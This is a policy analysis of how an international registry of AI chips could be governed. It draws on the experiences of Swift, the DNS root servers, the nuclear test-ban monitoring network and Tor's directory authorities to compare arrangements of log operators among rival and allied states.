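Bankruptcy needs a separate rule because an administrator raising money for creditors might try to sell the whole company, including its signing key, and the highest bidder could be a front for a rival state. The operator's contract should therefore require it to keep the key in a device that another organisation can disable. The registry should also stop accepting new receipts from the log as soon as insolvency proceedings begin.

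## What happened when rival states shared other infrastructure?

No government is known to have put pressure on the operators of Certificate Transparency (CT) logs, so CT's record offers little evidence of how a chip registry would hold up under political pressure. Four other systems offer better evidence. Banks in rival countries send each other payment instructions through Swift. Nearly every internet user depends on the root name servers. The nuclear test ban organisation collects readings from stations that its members run, and users of the anonymity network Tor rely on a few volunteers for the list of its relays.

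### Swift and the secret subpoenas

Swift is a Belgian cooperative that carries messages for more than 11,000 banks and companies. About 2,400 financial institutions own it and elect its 25 directors. The European Central Bank oversees it together with the central banks of eight European countries, the United States, Canada and Japan. Since 2012 the Chinese and Russian central banks have had seats in a wider forum, which Swift describes only as a place to share information about the oversight.

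Swift used to keep identical copies of its messages in two operating centres, one in Europe and one in the United States, to avoid losing any. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury served subpoenas on Swift's American branch. According to the Belgian Privacy Commission's *Summary of the opinion on the transfer of personal data* (2006), the subpoenas demanded messages in bulk, including messages about European payments, and did not name individual suspects. The Treasury put the messages in a "black box" and searched it for links to terrorism. Swift told its overseers, but the National Bank of Belgium thought the subpoenas were outside its remit. Swift did not tell the roughly 7,800 institutions whose messages it was handing over, and the public learned of the programme only when newspapers revealed it in June 2006.

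The commission found that Swift was caught between American and European law and had made "substantial errors of judgement". It thought Swift should have gone to European authorities at the start so that they could negotiate with Washington. Swift (2006) replied that its American branch had no choice. Its lawyers had advised that a court challenge would probably fail, and Swift believed that if it lost, it would also lose the limits it had negotiated, such as real-time monitoring of the Treasury's searches.

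The EU's data protection authorities, meeting as the Article 29 Working Party (2006), were harsher and called the transfer "hidden, systematic, massive and long-term". But the Belgian prime minister declined to take legal action to stop it (Los Angeles Times, *Belgian Panel Finds SWIFT Deal With U.S. Violates EU Privacy Law*). Two years later the Belgian commission changed its mind and concluded that Swift was complying with Belgian law, as Swift (2008) announced.

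The Swift case is good evidence that a state can get confidential records from a shared system for years without outsiders noticing. Swift had copied its data to a second country to make the network more reliable, and the US Treasury got access through that copy. A chip registry that gave every operator readable records would have the same weakness. Its overseers would also need explicit authority to deal with secret orders, since Swift's overseers knew about the subpoenas but did not think it was their job to intervene.

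### Moving the data to Switzerland

In June 2007 Swift announced a redesign that would, among other things, "allay data privacy concerns" about the subpoenas. Swift's *Distributed messaging topology enables multiple processing zones* describes the €150 million plan that its board approved, which included a new centre in Switzerland. Messages in the European zone would be stored in the existing European centre and those in the transatlantic zone in the United States, with a second copy of both in Switzerland.

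The new design took effect at the beginning of 2010. A message from a bank in Paris to one in Madrid no longer went to the American centre, so a subpoena served there could not reach it. Messages from Paris to New York still went to the American centre and could be subpoenaed there.

The United States then negotiated with the EU to regain access to the data it had lost. Swift's *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program* explains that, under an agreement in force since 1 August 2010, Swift must also hand over data from its EU centre when it receives a binding request. The agreement does not cover messages in the EU's scheme for ordinary euro payments. The European Parliament had rejected an earlier version in February 2010, and the final version requires Europol, the EU's police agency, to check each request.

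The move therefore protected European messages from direct American subpoenas for only about seven months. But it forced the United States to ask for access, and the Europeans got some conditions in return. For a chip registry, storing records in a second country would give that country's government a say in who reads them. Whether that government would refuse access depends on its interests. The EU also wanted to find terrorists' money, whereas China would have little reason to let American officials search Chinese chip records.

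### Cutting off Iranian and Russian banks

Swift says that it is neutral and has no authority to make sanctions decisions, but as a Belgian company it has to obey EU law. On 15 March 2012, Swift (2012) announced that an EU decision required it to disconnect the Iranian banks under European sanctions. Swift called the disconnection "an extraordinary and unprecedented step", and it took effect two days later. Swift reconnected many of the banks in 2016, after the nuclear deal with Iran.

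In November 2018 Swift again suspended some Iranian banks, although the EU had not told it to. The United States had left the nuclear deal and was restoring its own sanctions, which the EU opposed. Days before, the US Treasury secretary had warned that Swift itself could face sanctions if it kept serving the Iranian banks on the American list. Swift did not mention this warning in its explanation and instead cited the stability of "the wider global financial system", but it seems very likely that it acted because of American pressure. Neither Swift's base in Belgium nor the EU's opposition protected the Iranian banks, presumably because Swift and the large banks that own it could not risk losing access to the dollar.

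After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/345* (2022) banned financial messaging services for seven Russian banks, including VTB, from 12 March. The ban also covered their majority-owned Russian subsidiaries. By July 2026, more than 100 Russian banks were under bans that include financial messaging, according to the European Commission's *EU adopts 21st package of sanctions against Russia* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU unveils new sweeping sanctions against Russia targeting banks, energy, sports* (2026) reported that in November the Commission proposed removing about 60 more from Swift.

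The Russian central bank's place in SWIFT's oversight forum made no difference, since the forum could not block an EU regulation. Russia had started building its own messaging system in 2014, when European politicians first discussed cutting it off from SWIFT, and China launched its own payment system the next year. If a chip registry had one European operator and a committee of advisers from rival states, the committee would probably be unable to block EU regulations either, and the rival states would probably build their own registries.

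### Twelve operators and one list of domains

To find a website ending in .ru, a computer first has to learn which servers handle .ru addresses. It gets this from a root name server, which holds the root zone, a list of every top-level domain and their servers. Twelve organisations run the root servers. Nine are American, including NASA, the Defense Department, an army laboratory and the company Verisign. The other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Each of the twelve keeps copies of its server in many places, and together they run well over a thousand copies.

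These operators serve copies of the root zone, but ICANN, a non-profit organisation in California, approves changes to it, and Verisign edits the file. ICANN and Verisign also hold the keys that sign it. Until October 2016, the US Commerce Department had to authorise every change. If the Swedish operator altered its copy, anyone who checked the signatures would notice. Adding operators in more countries therefore makes the root zone easier to reach but doesn't give those countries any control over it.

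Ukraine asked ICANN to use that control against Russia four days after the invasion began. In a letter to ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, Fedorov (2022), then Ukraine's digital minister, called for sanctions "in the field of DNS regulation", meaning the domain name system. Digital Watch's *Ukraine asks ICANN to cut Russia off from the domain space* lists three requests:

- revoke .ru, .рф and .su, temporarily or permanently
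- help to revoke the security certificates of websites in those domains
- shut down root servers in Moscow and St Petersburg

Ukraine made a separate request to RIPE NCC, the Dutch association that registers internet addresses for Europe and some neighbouring regions. According to CircleID's *Ukrainian Representatives to ICANN Ask for Russia's Domain to Be Revoked*, Ukraine asked the association to withdraw the addresses of all its Russian members.

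ICANN refused Ukraine's request within days. Marby wrote of the internet that "no one actor has the ability to control it or shut it down," according to The Independent's *Russia to remain on internet as authorities refuse Ukraine's demand*. He added that ICANN's mission did not include punishing anyone, whatever the provocation. Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine's Big Ask* says Ukraine had arguably misunderstood how much power ICANN had.

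Ukraine was partly right about what was technically possible. The address it gave for the Russian root servers belongs to ICANN's own server, so ICANN could presumably have stopped serving the copies in Russia. That would have achieved little, because Russian users could have reached the other operators' servers. Removing .ru from the root zone, which ICANN and Verisign had the means to do, would have been much more serious. Most of the world would have lost access to .ru websites within about two days, as saved copies of the old entry expired.

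ICANN had a strong reason of its own to refuse to remove .ru. Its list of top-level domains matters only because everybody chooses to use it, and if ICANN had removed .ru, Russia would have set up a rival list and invited other countries to join. Russia had already passed a law in 2019 to prepare its own domain name system.

But ICANN's refusal is weak evidence of how an operator would respond to coercion, because Ukraine had no legal power over it. An American sanctions order would have been much harder to resist. RIPE NCC did not withdraw the Russian addresses either, but it has had to freeze the registrations of organisations on EU sanctions lists. Those organisations can keep using their addresses but can't transfer them or get new ones. The certificate authorities that revoked Russian certificates in 2022 also had to consider sanctions law.

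An earlier lawsuit is more relevant, because it put ICANN under pressure in its own country. Victims of terrorist attacks who had won damages against Iran tried to seize the .ir domain from ICANN. In 2016 an American appeals court refused, largely because the seizure would have harmed the many people and companies that used .ir addresses. The US government had supported ICANN, so the case does not show whether the domain would have survived without that support.

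### The monitoring stations that went silent

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it. Its organisation, the CTBTO, nevertheless has most of a planned network of 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries running. The stations detect ground vibrations, underwater sound, very low-pitched sound in the air, and airborne radioactive particles. The host country operates each station and sends signed data to Vienna, where every member can get it. This system is the most like a chip registry of the four, because rival states use it to check on each other.

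On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a naval test site at Nyonoksa in northern Russia killed at least five people and briefly raised radiation levels nearby. Many analysts suspected that Russia had been testing a nuclear-powered missile. Two of Russia's particle stations, Dubna and Kirov, stopped sending data on 10 August, and Russian officials blamed "communication and network issues", as The Fiji Times reported. Two more, Bilibino and Zalesovo, stopped on 13 August.

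The timing looked suspicious. The CTBTO's head, Lassina Zerbo, published a simulation in which the radioactive cloud reached Dubna on 10 August, Kirov on 11 August and Zalesovo on 13 August. Bilibino was outside the simulation's map, so its outage fits the theory less well. RFE/RL reported that Bilibino and a fifth station, Peleduy, were sending data again by 20 August.

Arms Control Wonk's *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (2019) discussed whether the stations could have failed together by chance. A rough calculation shows why people were sceptical. If Russia had seven such stations, as DW counted, and each was out of order 5% of the time for unrelated reasons, the chance of at least four being out of order on the same day would be about one in 5,000. But if the stations shared a communications link, one fault could have silenced several. Outsiders could not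 tell which had happened, and nobody has proved that Russia switched them off.

Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association thought that Russia probably wanted to hide technical details of its missile, which he called "not a legitimate reason" to stop sending data (The Moscow Times, 2019). Russia's deputy foreign minister said that sending data was voluntary. His argument had some merit, since the treaty was not in force and the stations are meant to detect nuclear tests, which the accident was not.

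The rest of the network kept working, and The Barents Observer reported that four stations had detected an event that coincided with the explosion. Vibrations and low-pitched sound travel across borders, so Russia could not have kept them from foreign stations. But a model that DW described had the cloud of particles travelling almost entirely over Russian territory, so other countries' stations were poor substitutes for the silent Russian ones. Similarly, adding foreign operators to a chip registry does not help detect a domestic sale if none of them receives a record of it.

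A chip registry could penalise silence more effectively than the CTBTO could, because it could refuse to recognise a transfer until enough operators had signed for it. When Russia went silent, the CTBTO could only ask for the data and tell the public it was missing.

A reluctant host can be slow to join such a network, as China was. The CTBTO did not certify its first Chinese station until 2016, twenty years after China signed the treaty. Russia, by contrast, withdrew its ratification in 2023 but said it would keep its stations running.

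Members pay for the network in shares based on the United Nations' scale, so the United States and China owe the most. The budget is roughly $130 million a year, nearly ten times the estimate for nine chip logs. A member that falls more than a year behind loses its vote until it pays. This penalty has limited force against a large contributor, because the organisation needs the money more than the contributor needs the vote. In 2001 the United States decided to stop paying for preparations for on-site inspections, while continuing to support the monitoring stations. A large contributor can therefore choose which parts of an agreement go ahead by withholding money from the others. In a chip registry, it might pay for the logs but not for the inspectors who check that the chips are at their recorded locations.

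### Tor's directory authorities

Tor hides who is communicating with whom by passing internet traffic through several volunteer-run relays. A user's software gets its list of relays from servers called directory authorities, which vote every hour on which relays to include. The software accepts the list only if more than half of the authorities have signed it, so with nine authorities it needs five signatures.

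In 2014 Tor had ten directory authorities, all in Europe and the United States, according to The Hacker News' *Tor Network Is Under Attack through Directory Authority Servers Seizures*. Nine of them voted on the main list. Their host countries included Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Austria.

*Possible upcoming attempts to disable the Tor network* (arma, 2014) warned on 19 December 2014 that somebody might try to disable Tor within days by seizing some of the nine servers that sign its list of relays. The Tor Project did not name its source. If the attackers had taken five servers offline, the rest could not have produced a valid list, and Tor would have stopped working for most users after about a day. Seizing five that were still running would have been worse, because the attackers might have been able to sign a list full of their own relays. The operators reduce this risk by keeping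 their long-term keys offline and using them only to approve temporary signing keys, and the operators of a chip log could do the same.

The warning caused some confusion. The Hacker News wrongly reported that somebody had already seized some of the authorities. The operator of a large group of relays then said that someone might have tampered with his servers. Roger Dingledine, one of Tor's founders, pointed out that these were ordinary relays, that Tor had more than a thousand like them, and that the authorities were quiet (quoted in Mirimir (2014), *Possible upcoming attempts to disable the Tor network*). By 31 December, the Tor Project's *Tor Weekly News* (2014) had reported that the threat had not materialised and that the other incidents were probably coincidences.

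Tor's users disagreed about how exposed its directory authorities were. One argued that a hostile government would attack this small group instead of thousands of relays. In *Possible upcoming attempts to disable the Tor network*, Puckey (2014) answered that taking down several servers in different places would be harder, and White (2014) thought that Russia could do little without help from other countries because of where the authorities were located.

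White's argument is reasonable for Russia but weaker for the United States. A month earlier, American police and police in sixteen European countries, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, had jointly shut down illegal websites on Tor. They could have tried to seize five authorities in the same way. If a registry's rules treated allies as one bloc, all nine voting authorities would arguably fall within it. Since nobody attempted a seizure, we can't tell from this episode whether the majority rule would have protected Tor.

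A real break-in is better evidence. In January 2010 Tor's developers found that intruders had got into two of the seven authorities it then had, one in the United States and one in Germany. Changing the list required signatures from four authorities, so the intruders could not change it with two. They seem not to have understood what they had found, like the intruder who broke into DigiCert's log ten years later. The majority rule gave the developers time to replace the keys, but nobody knows how well it would have worked against an attacker who was deliberately trying to gain control of enough authorities.

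### How the four compare with a chip registry

| System | Who could act alone | What held | What gave way | Did governments want it to work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swift | The EU over access, and the United States over data stored there | Service for other banks | Secrecy, and access for Iranian and Russian banks | Yes, for their own payments |
| Root servers | ICANN and Verisign over the list | Russia's domains stayed on it | Nothing in 2022 | Yes, for their own internet users |
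| Test ban network | Each host over its own stations | Detection by other stations | Data from several Russian stations | Yes, mainly to watch others |
| Tor's authorities | Nobody, since a majority has to sign | The list, during the 2010 break-in | Two servers in 2010 | Some did, and others blocked it |

Swift, like a chip registry, holds confidential records that intelligence agencies want. But Swift has a single operator, so several chip logs in rival states should be harder to control than Swift was. The root servers have many operators but one list, like a shared chip log with copies around the world. Their most useful lesson is that a registry has to divide the power to change the records as well as the work of storing them. The signing rules of Tor's authorities are the closest to those a chip registry would need, although the authorities publish a new list every hour and don't have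 to preserve old ones for decades.

A country that damaged Swift or the root servers would have disrupted its own banks and websites, which probably explains why states mostly tried to exclude their rivals rather than damage the systems. Attacking Tor carried no such risk. China blocks it, and the US government has helped to pay for it even as American intelligence agencies tried to break its anonymity.

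A chip registry would be closer to the test ban network, because each member would mainly want to see the other members' entries. The test ban is easier to maintain in one respect, because most states have no nuclear test to hide in a given year and so give up little secrecy by hosting stations. A state with a large AI programme would have chips to declare every month.

Exclusion would also work differently than it does with Swift. An Iranian bank suffers when Swift disconnects it because it wants to send payments. A Chinese laboratory cut off from a chip registry would suffer only if it needed foreign chips, repairs or cloud services from companies that refuse to deal in unregistered hardware. If it could buy everything it needed at home, exclusion would free it from inspection, and the United States would lose track of the laboratory's chips.

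## Which arrangement of operators could rival and allied states accept?

Most published plans for a chip registry put one organisation in charge. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes two linked records to help governments gain the ability to pause the training of dangerous AI models. Chip makers would report how many AI chips they produce and who buys them, and a separate database would track each chip's later owners, location and declared use. A new international body would keep this "centralized, tamper-proof registry". The paper suggests modelling the body on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and Intelsat. Intelsat is an odd model for a registry because governments set it up mainly to run communications satellites.

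Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest tracking serial numbers on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. Somebody would have to choose who runs those computers and in which countries, but their account of the two records doesn't cover this. They do give examples of who would decide which chips count: the American standards agency NIST, the EU's trade department, and the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. China is not among them, although Huawei designs AI chips there. They suggest punishing violators by cutting off their access to ASML's machines and to chip-design software. A Chinese official would probably see this arrangement as an international body for enforcing American export controls.

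Haydn Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement (2025) also builds on export controls. An international agency would certify how countries regulate advanced AI, and countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips. Scher and Thiergart think export controls would help if they kept most AI chips in a few countries, because fewer governments would then have to agree to monitoring. Scher and Thiergart add that the United States may not need an agreement while export controls and good security preserve its lead.

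The proposal closest to shared control, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), is about how states use their chips. It discusses monitoring devices that both sides have vetted and small computing clusters that both sides can guard. Baker, Kulp and colleagues worry that verification could concentrate information and power, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action. The same principle would suit the keys that sign a chip log.

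### The register that Nvidia already runs

Nvidia already keeps a partial register of where its chips are. Its Fleet Intelligence tool, introduced in 2025, lets customers prove which chips they have and where. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by 30 November 2026 the tool covered more than 100,000 chips and the US Commerce Department was using its records in audits. That is a little over 1% of the number of AI chips the main designers shipped in 2024, but Nvidia is about to make the tool compulsory for companies outside the United States that rent out its chips. Nvidia will also apply new US rules on remote access worldwide. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) expects this to affect Nvidia's partners in Malaysia and Singapore.

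Congress may soon make tracking a legal requirement. On 3 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators that smugglers were getting computers with its chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The same day Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quoted Politico's report that Scott had not previously signalled support for them.

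The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill by mid-October, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. Scott's approval was the last the chip bills needed to be added to the defence bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported on 4 December that the final text could appear within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the chip bills will probably become law, though negotiators could still change them.

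The Chip Security Act matters most for a registry. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. That version would give the Commerce Department a year to require some way of detecting whether exported AI chips have gone illegally to "destinations of concern". Commerce could choose software that checks a chip's location, or "periodic" audits at the buyer's site. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that periodic audits need not be unannounced, so a buyer could arrange the evidence before the auditors arrive. This is a good objection, and it also applies to an international registry.

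The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of Dutch and Japanese chip-making machines and give partner governments 150 days to align their own controls. In July, Beijing denounced these two measures and a third as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

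Records kept under the Chip Security Act could help the United States catch smugglers, but they would be a poor basis for a treaty because the Act covers only chips that go abroad. They would leave out the chips in American data centres, which China would most want to know about, and those that Huawei sells inside China.

### Five arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Coercion | Collusion | Loss of funding | A member walks out |
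|---|---|---|---|---|
| One international agency | The host and large members can press it, but a treaty can give it immunity | Insiders can falsify the only log unless outsiders countersign it | A large contributor can pay late | The agency keeps the old records |
| Allied operators only | Washington can press all of them | China would assume they were colluding | Unlikely while Washington wants the data | It survives losing a small ally, but not the United States |
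| One log per state, with rivals as witnesses | Each state controls its own log | A state can leave out chips without any accomplice | Each state pays for its own log | The state takes its readable records with it |
| Neutral hosts | Both rivals can press small states | A rival may secretly control some of them | They need a levy or shared fund | The logs stay where they are |
| A mixture of blocs | No bloc can falsify or stop the records alone | Two blocs together can | Losing one funder need not stop it | It needs a replacement operator |

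### The case for one agency

A single agency could hold the records and employ inspectors to check the chips against them. If 500 chips went missing, it would be clear that the agency should have noticed. The IAEA made a similar check in North Korea in 1992, when its inspectors analysed samples from a nuclear site and found signs that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared.

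Fewer people would also know the secrets if a single international agency ran the logs. Suppose each operator had a 10% chance of being forced to disclose the records, a figure invented for illustration. The chance of at least one forced disclosure would be 61% with nine operators that can all read the records, and 10% with a single agency. An international agency may also have better legal protection than a company. Austrian police can't search the IAEA's headquarters in Vienna without its permission, but they could get a warrant to search a private log operator elsewhere in the city.

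However, legal immunity does not keep out spies. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. A chip agency with staff from rival states would be an obvious target, and an intruder would need only one signing key to falsify its log.

The agency could deal with much of this by having witnesses in several blocs countersign its log. But sellers would still need somewhere else to register transfers the agency refused, and the agency could not stop a member from leaving. North Korea left the IAEA in 1994 and expelled its inspectors in 2002. The IAEA still had its old findings but could no longer check the sites.

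### Starting with allies

An allied registry could start much sooner than one that includes China. The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands provide most of the designs, factories, memory and machines behind advanced AI chips, so these five governments could record most new chips where they are made. If the Chip Security Act passes this December with its one-year deadline, the Commerce Department will have to impose tracking by the end of 2027. Waiting for China could take far longer, as it did for the test ban network. Even if China didn't trust an allied registry, its members could use it to catch smugglers.

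But allies' interests differ. ASML expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China, according to Faisal. The Dutch and Japanese governments may be reluctant to share their customs records with Washington just after it gave them 150 days to tighten their export controls. If they did join, China would still regard all five operators as one bloc.

An allied registry might also make a later agreement with China harder, because China would regard it as an export-control tool. The allies could reduce this problem by recording their own domestic chips from the start, including those in American data centres. They could also invite Chinese and Indian organisations to countersign the logs as witnesses, which would reveal very little. If China joined five years later, it would know that nobody had rewritten the early records, although it would still have to check whether they were complete.

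### National logs and neutral hosts

If each state ran its own log, China could keep its records at home, which would fit its restrictions on giving data to foreign authorities. Witnesses from rival states would countersign entries, which would prevent China from backdating them. Suppose inspectors make a surprise visit to a Chinese data centre in March and find 5,000 chips, but the witnesses had countersigned entries for only 4,000 of them before the visit. The operator can't add the other 1,000 to last year's records. If inspectors never find the building, though, China can leave out all 5,000. The completeness of any national log, including America's, therefore depends on inspections.

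Operators in neutral countries would officially keep the logs out of both rivals' hands, but a government that takes sides could secretly own one of them. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 100 countries. In 2020 journalists revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged many of the machines so that they could read customers' messages. A registry would therefore have to investigate a Swiss or Singaporean operator as thoroughly as a Chinese or American one.

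Neutral states can also depend on the rivals for chips. In his opening statement, Scott named Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand as places where Chinese developers were using American chips remotely (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Governments that want to keep buying those chips for their data centres would find it hard to refuse an American request. Other neutral states depend just as much on trade with China. Neutral hosts are attractive mainly because their logs would keep running if either rival left.

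### A mixture of blocs

For a treaty between rivals, a mix of operators from different blocs seems best. Three could come from an American bloc, three from a Chinese bloc and three from states outside both, and a transfer would need receipts from any five of the nine. A separate agency would employ the inspectors but hold none of the signing keys. It could compare the logs with what its inspectors found in data centres, and nobody would have to rely on it for the integrity of the logs.

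This arrangement could fail if a member leaves. Suppose China leaves and takes its three operators with it. Six remain, three neutral and three American or allied. The registry would then have to require at least four receipts to stop the American bloc from hiding a transfer, but no more than three to stop it from blocking one, so no threshold would prevent both. Adding a fourth neutral operator and requiring four receipts would solve the problem, so the registry should have that operator ready before any member leaves.

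If the United States left instead, the arithmetic would be the same but the damage would be worse. American companies sell most of the world's AI chips, and the US government could tell them to stop submitting records. The remaining operators could still record resales and Chinese-made chips, but they would have no factory records for most new chips.

Agreeing on which countries belong to which bloc would also take years. An allied registry with foreign witnesses therefore seems the most realistic start, as long as its members are willing to give up control when China joins. They might refuse, since by then they would be used to running it.

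### Why would China join?

China has little reason to join a registry that starts from American export data, because the data's purpose is to find chips that should not be in China. Suppose a laboratory in Shenzhen has 2,000 smuggled Nvidia chips. If it registers them, American investigators could use the serial numbers to trace the dealer who supplied them. The laboratory might therefore leave them out, and the registry would be incomplete from the start.

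An amnesty could help by letting states declare every chip they held on a certain date without explaining how they got it. Only later transfers would need receipts. This would probably be unpopular in Congress. Scott said of advanced chips going to China that "that door must be slammed shut", and an amnesty would look like a reward for obtaining them. But nobody is likely to recover most of those chips, and a treaty would need to count them.

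The United States could also offer to sell more chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that if governments could verify how buyers used exported chips, the United States could replace bans on whole countries with narrower rules. That would be a strong incentive, but the AI Overwatch Act would rule out offering Blackwell-class chips until at least mid-2028. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, though it sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips there last quarter. China has less to lose by staying outside the registry if it can legally buy fewer chips.

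A reliable count of American chips may be a better incentive for China, because it doesn't depend on America selling anything. American companies have far more AI computing power than Chinese ones, and China has to estimate how much from announcements, leaks and spying. Chinese leaders might accept inspections in return for better figures, especially if they feared the United States was preparing a very large training run.

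A crisis could also change both governments' minds. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated fairly soon after the Cuban Missile Crisis. If an AI disaster had the same effect, governments would want a registry within months. It would help if somebody had already built and tested one, even if neither government had been willing to use it before the disaster.

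### Why would the United States show China its chips?

Scott asked at the hearing whether the country could trust even "supposedly American companies" with this technology "without perpetual oversight". Senators who feel that way about Nvidia are unlikely to approve sending chip records to an operator in Shanghai, and a treaty would need the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. They would also have a reasonable security concern, because a list of every AI data centre and its chip count would help anyone planning sabotage.

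The operator in Shanghai could sign hashes of encrypted records without being able to read them. It would still see how many entries arrived and when, and from 100,000 new entries in a week it might infer that somebody was filling a large data centre. Sellers could hide this by adding dummy entries so that they send the same number every day. Inspectors could recognise the dummies after decryption.

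The records could also list only each chip's region at first. Scher and Thiergart note that location checks built into chips might reveal only roughly where each chip is. Inspectors would eventually need addresses. But the largest data centres are already visible in satellite images, so for those the registry would mostly reveal the number of chips.

The United States would probably want to exempt military and intelligence sites, and China would then demand the same exemption. If the treaty exempted all military sites, either side could build a laboratory on one and fill it with chips. Exempting small sites isn't safe either, because several groups of about 5,000 chips might train a large model together, as Scher and Thiergart warn. A fixed allowance of, say, 10,000 secret chips per state would be safer than exempting all military sites. Each state would still log hashes of these chips' serial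 numbers, so that it could not secretly swap them for others.

A member might also join, learn what it wanted, and leave, and nobody could take the information back. The two sides could limit the loss by exchanging national totals first, then regional totals, and individual records only after several successful rounds of inspections. The treaty could require a year's notice before withdrawal, with inspections continuing until the withdrawal took effect, although a state that had decided to cheat would probably stop cooperating sooner.

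### How would Chinese-made chips enter?

American export records can't cover a chip that Huawei designs, a Chinese factory makes and a Chinese laboratory buys. The registry would have to record such a chip at the factory. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that chip makers log every batch of wafers, the silicon discs on which they make chips, and that inspectors compare these logs with factory output and shipping documents.

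Counting wafers is not enough, because many chips on a wafer don't work. Suppose a factory processes 10,000 wafers a month with 60 AI chips on each, and reports that 40% work. If the true figure is 50%, it can divert 60,000 working chips a month even though every wafer is in the log. Inspectors would have to count the rejects or test samples themselves. They could also count the high-bandwidth memory that goes into finished products, since a factory that reported 240,000 chips would have trouble explaining why it had bought memory for 300,000.

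China would be reluctant to let foreigners check its chip factories' production figures. The share of chips that work shows how far the factories have advanced, and American officials would want to know that when they write the next export controls. Inspectors from neutral states could check the figures and report only the number of finished chips. But China would have to trust them not to pass the other figures to Washington, and it has a reason for doubt because the CIA secretly owned Crypto AG, a cipher-machine company based in neutral Switzerland.

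China would presumably want equal access to the factories that make Nvidia's chips, most of which are in Taiwan, but it would not sign a treaty that treated Taiwan as a state. The World Trade Organization avoided this problem in 2002 by admitting Taiwan as a "separate customs territory", and a chip registry could do the same. Taiwan's largest chip maker, TSMC, would still have to let Chinese inspectors, or people China trusted, into the factories that its Chinese competitors would most like to copy.
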